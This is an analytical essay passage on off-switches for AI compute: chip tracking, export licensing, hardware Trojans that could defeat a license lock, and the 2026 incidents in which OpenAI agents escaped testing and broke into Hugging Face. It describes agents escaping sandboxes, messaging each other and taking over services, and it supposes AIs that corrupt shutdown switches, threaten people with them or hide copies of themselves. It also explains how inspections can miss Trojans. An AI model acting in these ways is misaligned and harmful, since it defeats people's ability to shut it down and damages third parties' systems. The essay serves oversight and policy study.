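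Location records could still help people withdraw compute from an AI. Colgan and colleagues listed difficulty finding the right building as one reason a power cut could fail, and a current register of chips would narrow the search. Officials would still have to learn which chips the AI was running on, and someone would have to go there and switch them off.

### China's complaint and Nvidia's reply

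In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the alleged risk of backdoors (hidden ways for outsiders to gain access) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could be located or disabled remotely. The Trump administration had lifted a restriction on H20 sales only weeks before. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoors.

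Nvidia set out the broader objection in a company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Export Compliance Daily covered in early August in *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars as well as in AI data centers. Engineers normally protect such systems with several layers of defense, so that no single failure brings everything down. Nvidia argued that a kill switch would undo this protection by giving an attacker a single way to stop every chip at once. Manufacturers hurry to fix accidental flaws that researchers find, such as the processor vulnerabilities Spectre and Meltdown, but they could not fix a flaw that the law required them to build in.

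The company's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The government kept access to the keys that could unscramble users' communications. Researchers found flaws that would have let outsiders tamper with the system, and customers distrusted the device because they knew the government had access. CSIS adds that European and Asian firms began selling alternatives by advertising their privacy, while American companies lost business.

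Nvidia also rejects the comparison between kill switches and remote wiping of stolen phones, because phone owners choose and control that feature. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

The point about a single target is strongest against a switch triggered by a remote command, because anyone who stole the ability to send that command could halt chips around the world. It is weaker against expiring licenses, because a stolen signing key cannot stop anyone's chips. An attacker would have to keep the signing service disabled until the licenses ran out. An AI that gained control of the service could also threaten to let hospitals' licenses lapse if people tried to shut it down.

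Expiring licenses do little to address the complaint about the car dealer. The buyer would still need someone else's permission to use a machine he had paid for, even if the license requirement were publicly announced and therefore not a secret backdoor.

### What the bill's supporters reply

Supporters answer that Nvidia is objecting to measures the bill does not contain. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, software that measures signal delay would work openly, under the chip owner's control, and could neither slow the chip nor read its data. The group quotes Nvidia's statement that software features under a user's control are not hardware backdoors. It also distinguishes location checks from the Clipper Chip, which required special hardware, used secret algorithms and was meant to let the government read private messages. Under the bill, companies would keep the location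 data and notify the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Data centers without a network connection could use inspections instead.

The group argues that the government can currently prevent smuggling only by refusing sales to whole regions, which also drives buyers away. If officials could check where chips were, they could approve more of those sales.

These replies are persuasive about tracking, but the group says that it, like Nvidia, doesn't want kill switches in chips. A proposal to withdraw computing power through the chip would therefore start with opposition from Nvidia and from some of the people who fought Nvidia over tracking.

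In August 2025, Export Compliance Daily reported another worry, that a tracking requirement might lead to more intrusive controls. That worry has some basis, since Foster had spoken of blocking unlicensed chips before the bill was introduced.

### From optional software to a requirement

Industry groups continued to resist. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite, recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

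Nvidia's products support Foster's account. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that the company had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia sold the resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence, to customers as a way to monitor their chips across several data centers. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether the tool could prevent smuggling, Nvidia avoided the question and called the diversion of chips insignificant, according to Infobae.

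Nvidia's position changed after a scandal the next month. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and American authorities are investigating whether some of them reached China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Jensen Huang returned as chief executive after 11 days.

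On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool, so the Commerce Department could audit the identity and location of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than the estimated number smuggled in 2024.

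Three days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The year before, he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. He also told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but had stopped selling to it after it blocked some inspections (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Inspections are one way companies could comply with the Chip Security Act, but this episode suggests they work badly when the customer has something to hide.

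### The defense bill

Shortly before that hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reported that his was the last approval needed from congressional leaders. The same bill would include a measure limiting both sales of advanced chips to China and Chinese firms' use of chips in foreign data centers, and another restricting sales of chipmaking equipment.

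The defense bill had not passed as of early December 2026. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Negotiators had not released the combined text when Scott gave his approval, and both chambers would have to vote on it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so its prospects are good, but Nvidia and the White House got a different chip measure removed from the previous year's bill.

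President Trump would then have to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have little choice, because the same bill contains military spending he wants.

If the Act passes, Commerce will probably require exported chips to carry a tracking or inventory mechanism, but no off switch.

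### Foster's plan to license chips

Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that revives the second of his original rules. Companies would need licenses to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its license before it could connect. His party will control the House by then, which should at least help the bill get a hearing.

Foster has not published the text of his plan, and some of the missing details would determine whether it let people withdraw compute. If a chip checked its license only when it started or joined a network, its owner could keep it running after officials canceled the license by never restarting it. A license could stop a running chip only if it expired after a set time or amount of use, as in Petrie's designs.

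Export law covers who has a chip and where it is. An AI running on properly licensed chips in an approved country could therefore break its agreement with humans, and officials would have no grounds under export law to refuse a license. To cover such a case, Congress would have to make the AI's conduct a ground for refusal and extend the license requirement to chips inside the United States. That extension would affect the largest American technology companies, which have so far been able to treat chip tracking as a problem for foreign buyers.

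But once chips could check licenses for export control, using the same check against a misbehaving AI would require a change in the rules and no new hardware. Foster's plan is therefore the more promising route to an off switch, even though it doesn't address AI conduct.

### Why foreign buyers would avoid the switch

A foreign government that buys chips that the United States can disable has to consider every reason an American official might have for disabling them, including a trade dispute or a war. CSIS compares the chips to the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the jet, partly because they worry that the United States could control it through its software.

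American officials might hesitate to shut down an AI that American hospitals rely on, because their own public would suffer, and that hesitation makes a shutdown threat less credible. Foreign chip buyers have the opposite worry, that officials would be too willing to act. If officials refused licenses to a data center abroad, most of the disruption would fall on people who cannot vote them out of office. The threat is therefore most believable against foreign customers, who are also free to buy elsewhere.

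Suppose American chips are worth 100 to a buyer over their lifetime, and slower chips without a switch are worth 80. The buyer prefers the slower chips if

(chance of a shutdown) × (loss from a shutdown) > 20.

In an invented example, a company that would lose 50 from a shutdown would stop buying American chips only if it thought the chance of one was above 40%, while a national health service that would lose 400 would switch at anything above 5%. The customers most dependent on AI would therefore leave first, moving their computing to chips that American officials could not stop. An AI looking for somewhere safe to run would prefer the same chips.

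How many buyers would leave depends on what else they can buy. Transformer warned that a requirement could help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, but noted that Huawei's chips remained far behind in quality and quantity. CSIS thinks that firms in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could also benefit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that China cannot yet make enough chips to meet world demand. That limits the immediate losses, but buyers who fear an off switch have a reason to pay for more factories.

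China's complaint about the H20 also shows that buyers can fear a switch that may not exist. Nvidia could only deny that the chip had one, and a customer cannot easily inspect billions of transistors to check. A licensing system with published rules might worry some buyers less than a denial they cannot verify, particularly if their own governments could renew the licenses. Aarne and Petrie recommend that any one of several governments be able to keep a chip running, which would reassure these buyers but make a joint shutdown much harder.

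### How much computing power a switch would reach

Even if every buyer accepted the switch, it would reach only the chips that had one. Suppose the world's installed AI compute grows 2.5 times a year (a round assumption), and every new chip from today carries a switch. Call the present stock 1. After one year the total is 2.5, of which 1.5 is new, so the switch covers 60%. After two years it covers 5.25 out of 6.25, or 84%. In general, with growth g, the share covered after t years is

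1 − 1/g^t.

If compute only doubled each year, the switch would cover 50% and then 75%. If it tripled, the shares would be 67% and 89%.

These percentages rise quickly, but the number of chips without a switch stays the same. If an AI needs more computing power than the systems people could use against it, a small share of chips without switches leaves it weak. If it only needs somewhere to survive, the number of those chips matters more than their share. The 140,000 chips reportedly smuggled in 2024, if they were as capable as H100s, could form 46 clusters of 3,000, each big enough to run many copies of a large language model. Nobody outside the smuggling networks has a list of where they are.

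New chips cannot include a hardware switch immediately either, because major design changes take two to three years, according to Transformer and CSIS. Manufacturers would keep selling chips without a switch in the meantime. The next table shows the situation four years after a decision to require a switch, when total compute would be 39 times today's.

| Situation (growth of 2.5 times a year) | Share covered after four years | Compute without a switch (today's total = 1) |
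|---|---|---|
| Every new chip has a switch at once | 97% | 1 |
| Design takes two years | 84% | 6.25 |
| Design takes three years | 60% | 15.6 |
| Design takes two years, and one new chip in ten then lacks a working switch | 76% | 9.5 |
| Design takes three years, and one new chip in ten then lacks a working switch | 54% | 18 |

Fast growth helps coverage once the switch is ready, but before then it adds to the stock that the switch will never cover. Old chips do wear out, but if a fifth of the uncovered stock went out of use each year after a two-year design period, it would only fall from 6.25 times today's total stock to 4 times by the end of the fourth year.

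The "one in ten" in the table mainly represents chips from rival manufacturers and chips whose owners have disabled the switch. Smuggling alone would not put a new chip out of reach, because the chip would still need fresh licenses. Chips that have already been smuggled are harder to control. Petrie's firmware license check could cover them only if their owners installed it, and someone hiding a chip from American officials has a strong reason to refuse.

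The draft Chip Security Act applies only to exported chips, so a switch added under it would have much lower coverage than any row of the table shows. If half of all new compute stayed in the United States, a switch that took two years to design would cover 42% after four years.

Delay also has a downside, which the same formula can measure. Nineteen months passed between the introduction of the Act and Scott's approval in December 2026. At the assumed rate, the world's stock of AI compute grew more than fourfold in that time, and none of it had the kind of switch Foster wants.

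## Corrupting the switch during chip design and manufacture

The coverage figures above assume that a new chip with a switch will stop when people want it to. An adversary could make a corrupted switch look sound by using a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change made to a chip during its design or manufacture. In a licensed chip, a Trojan might keep the processor running after the license expired. Unlike software, a finished chip cannot be patched to remove a Trojan.

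Deliberate corruption of a chip supply chain by an AI is hypothetical. In the experiments described below, human researchers made the changes to test what inspectors could detect. But AI tools now do part of the design and checking on many new chips, so an AI with a reason to weaken a shutdown mechanism might not need to break into any system to do it.

### From written design to signed firmware

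A chip starts as a written specification. Engineers turn it into register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip's logic. They add ready-made design blocks from other firms and verify that the result behaves as specified. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then helps them turn the code into a layout file, which sets the shape and position of every part. A foundry such as TSMC manufactures the chip from the layout. After testing and packaging, the chip maker loads cryptographic keys into the chip and supplies signed firmware.

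| Step | Who or what could alter the switch | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Written design | Designers, AI coding tools | A way around the license check |
| Bought-in blocks | Suppliers, the team that combines the blocks | A hidden fault from outside the company |
| Verification | Verification engineers, AI tools that write tests | A fault that no test looks for |
| Layout | Layout engineers, EDA software | A circuit that differs from the verified code |
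| Manufacture | Foundry staff, anyone who can change the files sent to the foundry | A chip that differs from its layout |
| Testing and packaging | Test engineers, test software | A faulty chip that passes |
| Keys and firmware | Firmware writers, whoever loads or holds the keys | A chip that obeys the wrong authorizer or skips the check |

Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, that a Trojan circuit can enter a chip only before packaging. Firmware can be changed for much longer, which matters for Petrie's simpler design, where firmware alone checks the license. Jim Montgomery of the security company TXOne complained to *Semiconductor Engineering* that nobody validates or reviews the open-source code in AI chips' firmware.

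Rekhi and colleagues rate the danger from different groups of conspirators on a scale from 0 to 10. If the designer, the integrator (who combines the blocks) and the manufacturer all collude, the danger is 10. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. These scores are meaningful only as a ranking. The danger falls further without the designer because a designer knows which combinations of inputs are so rare that a Trojan triggered by one would probably stay inactive during testing. A manufacturer has to add circuitry to a finished layout, where inspectors may notice it.

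Collusion normally requires several people to agree on a plan and keep it secret, but copies of one AI model working for the designer, the toolmaker and the test team might not need to recruit anyone.

A lock that never works would be easy to find, because the factory could let a short license expire on every chip and reject any that kept running. A careful adversary would therefore make the lock fail only after a rare signal, so that the chip passed every drill but kept running in the real shutdown. A Trojan could also stop chips that should keep running. *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes an extreme case in which an attacker paralyzes part of a telephone network at the push of a button. An AI could threaten to trigger such a Trojan if people tried to shut it down.

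### How much of the design work AI does

An AI tool assists when an engineer sets the task and decides whether to use the result. It would have unsupervised control if its changes went into a product without anyone examining them. Most of the evidence is about tools that assist engineers.

Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports a survey of 604 people in the industry. Of these, 82.8% said they used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated into the process. They used it mainly to trace faults, write tests and measure how much of a design the tests covered.

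AI systems have already shaped circuits in OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, which was built to run AI. Its engineers went from initial RTL code to a design ready for manufacture in nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said this usually takes 18 months to two years. He said that AI had helped throughout and that "we didn't replace our engineers". OpenAI reported on November 18, 2026, that its models had improved circuits used in the manufactured chip and that it was applying the same approach to hardware from AMD.

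Claims that AI can design chips autonomously come mostly from companies selling such systems. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report that an agent built by their company, Verkor, turned a 219-word list of requirements into a complete processor layout in 12 hours without human help. They compare the processor's performance to that of a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. The layout measures 0.07 millimeters on each side, so an H100, at about 800 square millimeters, has more than 160,000 times its area. Some in the industry objected that the training data for the agent's underlying models probably included similar open designs. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that an improved version of the agent took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models.

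Commercial tools are moving in the same direction. In July 2026 Synopsys (2026), a leading EDA company, announced a "fully autonomous" verification agent that it said could produce verified RTL code up to 50 times faster than older methods. People still supply the specification and the design, and customers were still evaluating the product. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reported that a Synopsys platform with seven specialized agents would be generally available by the end of the year. In February, Nvidia and two other chip companies were already in early use of an earlier agent from Cadence, a competitor (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Cadence expected to offer its most autonomous version to selected customers in the second half of 2026, according to Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*.

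For a shutdown mechanism, autonomous verification is more worrying than autonomous design, because engineers would catch a corrupted design during verification. An agent that wrote both the circuit and its tests could leave a flaw in the circuit and omit the test that would expose it. Human supervision may also become superficial. If an agent does several weeks of work in an afternoon, the engineer who approves it will probably read only a summary.

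Accidental faults already get past verification in most projects. Only 5% of respondents who design custom chips reported that their first manufactured version succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Engineers find such faults later because the chips malfunction, but a dormant Trojan causes no malfunction until someone triggers it. Each corrected version also requires another set of files, which an adversary could alter on the way to the foundry.

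### What the Trojan experiments found

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker et al., 2013) describes changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon that conventional optical inspection and electrical tests can miss. Special electron microscopy can reveal such changes, but Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues expect that inspecting an entire chip this way would be costly and difficult (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026). *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (Yang et al., 2016) shows that a Trojan can be extremely small and confined to one spot. *TroLLoc* (2024), a paper on protecting chip layouts, cites several defenses, including R2D2, which looks for an A2 Trojan while the chip is running. The detector would have to come through the same supply chain as the chip.

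Puschner and colleagues (2023) tested whether inspectors could find changes by comparing four chips with their design files. The chips had feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. The researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files, which then no longer matched the chips. Colleagues who did not know what had changed, or where, photographed the lowest layers of the chips with an electron microscope and used software to check more than 1.5 million standard cells (small ready-made circuits that carry out basic logic) against the design files.

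They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip, where one speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The software also raised about 500 false alarms, or one for every 3,000 cells.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images in 2026 by comparing the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections visible in each cell. Their comparison covers 24 of the 40 changes, six on each chip.

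| Feature size | Missed in 2023 | Missed by the new method | False alarms in 2023 | False alarms with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

Dorschel and colleagues write that their method reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but by their own figures it did so on only two. On the 65-nanometer chip, the software often misclassified bright spots in the images as vias. The method found all six changes on the 28-nanometer chip, but six is a small sample. A method that found only 61% of such changes would still find all six about one time in twenty.

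An informed attacker could make changes that are harder to detect than the random ones in this test. Dorschel and colleagues found that the set of standard cells used in each of the four chips included pairs that had different functions but looked almost the same in the images. At 28 nanometers, their method could not tell the cells apart in five pairs. If someone swapped one of these cells for its look-alike, an inspector would not see the change. Sharper images alone would not solve this, because the cells are too similar.

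Designers can avoid the ambiguous cells. Dorschel and colleagues excluded all nine cell types in the five pairs from a 28-nanometer design. The design grew by 0.013%, and its timing and power use worsened by less than 0.05%. A foundry employee could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

Neither study included a chip with features smaller than 28 nanometers, and AI chips such as the H100 use much finer processes. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to tell apart as they shrink, but they hope their method will still work as long as the vias stay visible. Until someone tests the method on an advanced AI chip, nobody can reliably estimate the chance of spotting a Trojan in one.

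### How many chips to inspect

This kind of imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose a share f of all chips has an altered switch and imaging recognizes the alteration with probability q. If inspectors image n chips at random, they find at least one altered chip with probability

1 − (1 − fq)^n.

| Chips altered | Chance that imaging recognizes the change | Chips imaged | Chance of finding at least one |
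|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 0% (look-alike cells) | Any number | 0% |
| All, because the design was altered | 0% (chips match the corrupted reference) | Any number | 0% |

At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, a sample of 300 would cost $9 million before any laboratory work, or 0.03% of the value of a production run of a million chips. The remaining risk is larger than it looks, because if 1% of those million chips ignored their licenses, an AI could use 10,000 of them, enough for three large clusters.

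Inspectors must sample chips from the whole production run, because an adversary could send all the altered chips to one data center and escape tests of shipments to other customers. If someone instead altered the masks, the stencils a foundry uses to print chips, every chip made from them would carry the change. Imaging one chip could be enough to find it, if the change was visible.

False alarms may limit inspection more than the number of chips does. Petrie's design has 10,000 security blocks of about 9,000 logic gates each, or 90 million gates. If each gate counts as one cell and the 2023 rate of false alarms applies, the security blocks alone would produce 30,000 false alarms per chip. At one minute each, checking them would take 500 hours per chip, or 150,000 hours for 300 chips. Software could dismiss many of these alarms if they appear at the same place on other chips, but it could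 then also dismiss a Trojan printed from altered masks, which would appear at the same place on every chip.

Inspecting more chips doesn't help when the design itself is corrupt, because inspectors would compare each chip with a layout that already contained the Trojan and find a match. Puschner's and Dorschel's teams both treat the design files as correct, and Dorschel and colleagues explicitly exclude malicious designers and corrupted EDA tools. Their results therefore don't cover Trojans introduced during design, which is the source Rekhi and colleagues consider most dangerous and the stage where AI tools are used most.

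### Protecting the design

A license lock is much easier to protect than an entire AI chip, because people can read and test a small circuit far more thoroughly. They would also have to check that no computation can bypass the lock.

**Human custody of reference files.** Once people have approved a design, they can compute its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Several people could keep the fingerprint on paper or on isolated computers and check the file against it before the foundry makes its masks. Dorschel and colleagues likewise recommend authenticated file transfers, strict limits on access and records of every change. The main drawback of these precautions is that they slow down revisions. They protect a good design from later alteration but would not remove a Trojan that was already in it.

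**Formal verification.** Formal verification proves mathematically that a circuit has a stated property in every state it can reach, for instance that no operation passes while the license allowance is zero. Ordinary tests try only some inputs, so they can miss a Trojan that waits for a rare one, but a proof covers rare inputs too. The work requires specialists and becomes much harder as circuits grow, so a proof about the lock is more realistic than a proof about the whole chip. A proof also covers only the properties someone thought to state, and it does not cover changes made at the foundry. Nvidia's engineers plan to use Cadence's AI agents to run a formal verification tool, according to PCIM's *Cadence unveils industry’s first fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design*. People should write the properties themselves, because an agent could leave out an important one.

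Two independent teams could design the lock from the same specification and compare the results. Doing this for a whole chip would be very expensive. Verification already takes roughly half of project time, and most projects run late, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Petrie's plan to mix several kinds of lock on one chip offers a cheaper version, in which a different team designs each kind. An AI would then have to corrupt every kind, because any lock that still worked would halt its part of the chip.

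Two teams that use the same AI model are less independent than they look. If each team misses a given Trojan 10% of the time, independently of the other, both miss it 1% of the time. But if a flaw in the shared model makes both teams miss it in 5% of cases, both miss it about 6% of the time overall, and most of the benefit of the second team is lost.

**Open designs.** Publishing the lock's design would let outside experts look for faults, and it might reassure foreign buyers who fear a secret switch. Attackers could study it too, but a lock that relies on signed licenses should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. Chip makers guard their designs closely and would probably refuse to publish the surrounding logic. Buyers would still need imaging to check whether their chips matched the published design.

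**Tools that predate capable AI.** A company could design the chip with older software on isolated computers. Old tools may not support the newest manufacturing processes, and engineers would lose the time that AI saves. If a nine-month project again took 18 to 24 months, the world's stock of AI compute without the switch would grow two- to threefold during the delay, at the growth rate assumed earlier. Older tools therefore make more sense if used only for designing the lock and for a final comparison of the layout with the approved code.

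Designers could combine these measures at modest cost if they kept the lock small and simple. People would write its specification and properties, two teams would check it with different tools, and officials would keep the fingerprint of the approved layout. An AI could still persuade the people involved that a late change was harmless, especially if the project was behind schedule and the change made the chip faster.

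### Few companies to guard, few to corrupt

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the concentration of the AI chip industry as an advantage for governments. TSMC makes the chips, Nvidia designs most of them, and ASML and a few others supply the manufacturing equipment. Most of these companies are in the United States or allied countries. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips. Governments could therefore impose strict security on a few sites without burdening the makers of ordinary chips.

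The same concentration gives an AI few targets, and the tools are becoming concentrated too. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) reports that all three leading EDA companies built their new agents on Nvidia's AI software, and that Nvidia's engineers are to use Cadence's agents to check Nvidia's chips. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two companies are building a model that will operate EDA tools. A hidden flaw in one of these models could reach many chip designs at once.

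Which effect matters more depends on what the AI needs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one closely guarded company makes all AI chips and an AI has a 2% chance of corrupting them. Alternatively, suppose ten less well-guarded companies each make a tenth of the chips, and the AI has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each company's chips.

| | One company | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|
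| Average share of chips corrupted | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that at least some chips are corrupt | 2% | 65% |
| Chance that at least half the chips are corrupt | 2% | 0.16% |

Spreading production across ten companies is safer than relying on one if people can tolerate some chips that will not stop, but not a majority. If the AI could survive a shutdown on just a few such chips, one company is safer because people have fewer sites to guard. Ten companies could also fail together if they all relied on the same AI model to check their designs. People would then have to guard ten sites without being protected against losing most of the switches at once.

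Industry concentration helps security most at the foundry, where guards can control who enters, lock up the masks and search people as they leave. It helps least in design software, because an update to a shared AI model can reach every customer on the same day, and few of them could tell what had changed. Governments that wanted the benefits of concentration would therefore need at least one way to check the switch without the industry's shared AI tools, and would have to keep funding it through years when it found no problems.

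## What AI companies switched off after the 2026 agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that AI agents in security tests had broken into other organizations' computers. Each company could stop its own models by ordinary means, although neither had chips with expiring licenses. What they stopped, and how soon, is evidence of how people behave when they have a reason to switch off an AI and are able to do it.

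### Twelve days from escape to containment

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers in a version with more safeguards, and a research model it did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment on July 8 and searched the internet for material that would help with their test tasks. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The research model carried out most of the intrusion.

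Hugging Face ended the attack itself two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The company disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, and on July 20 its investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face.

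| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet (July 8) | OpenAI begins containment (July 20) | 12 |
| Attack on Hugging Face begins (July 11) | OpenAI begins containment (July 20) | 9 |
| Attack on Hugging Face ends (July 13) | OpenAI begins containment (July 20) | 7 |
| Monitoring tool raises the alert (July 19) | OpenAI begins containment (July 20) | About 1 |
| OpenAI begins containment (July 20) | Staff report the research model and its relatives shut down (July 23) | 3 |
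| OpenAI begins containment (July 20) | Staff find and stop one more version (July 29) | 9 |

The alert came after eleven of the first twelve days had passed, so a faster off switch would have saved about a day. The version OpenAI found on July 29 was a lightly used checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from one point in its training. OpenAI controlled the model and the systems running it, yet evidently had no complete list of the copies in use. Officials trying to withdraw compute from an AI would have a harder search if it hid its copies.

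OpenAI had also passed up earlier chances to stop. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led responders to agents in the same kind of test that later produced the attack, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume on July 7, a day before agents escaped by another route. OpenAI later said that the leaders handling the July 5 incident had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

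The decision on June 27 to leave the test running is the most discouraging part of this record. The staff had a real alert and a working switch, and no customer relied on the test, so stopping it would have done little harm. They presumably left it running because they didn't think the activity was serious. Misjudgments like this one weaken the threat to leave, and the model in the first section doesn't include them.

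Most of these dates come from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. But Redwood Research (2026) explains that their review focused on July 7 to 13 and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI set those limits, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Nobody outside the company has published a check of how quickly it responded.

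Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* attributes them to a misconfigured environment at an outside testing company. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have remained unaware that it had a reason to stop.

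### What the companies stopped, and for how long

The companies chose what to stop and when to resume in the pauses listed in the next table. No law required the pauses, and none of the bills that followed the attack was in force. Several of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

| What stopped | How long | Effect on paying customers |
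|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and models derived from it | From July 20–25, with no announced return | None, because customers never had it |
| Some reinforcement learning on OpenAI models meant for release | Two weeks | None reported |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | None at the time, though later models may arrive later |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 | None reported |
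| Release of OpenAI's next model, Astra | Delayed for several weeks | Customers waited longer for a new model |
| Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased Anthropic models | "Several weeks" | None reported |
| Some of Anthropic's training environments | Some still paused on August 31 | None reported |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on July 20 OpenAI shut down the service that gave agents isolated computers to work in during training. OpenAI also paused research use of its leading models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

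OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week training pause on August 18, after it had ended. OpenAI slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and because of early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance. Astra had no part in the attack, so OpenAI was partly acting on a danger that had not yet caused harm. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

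By September 1, OpenAI had restarted its largest run and was preparing to release Astra, but it was still holding back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Later that month, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI also expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

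On October 23, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training on October 1, now without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI counted 11 days for the September pause, which puts its start at September 20. Singh's news report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the model's internet access to September 2. If that is right, OpenAI waited 18 days before pausing, but the date may be an error.

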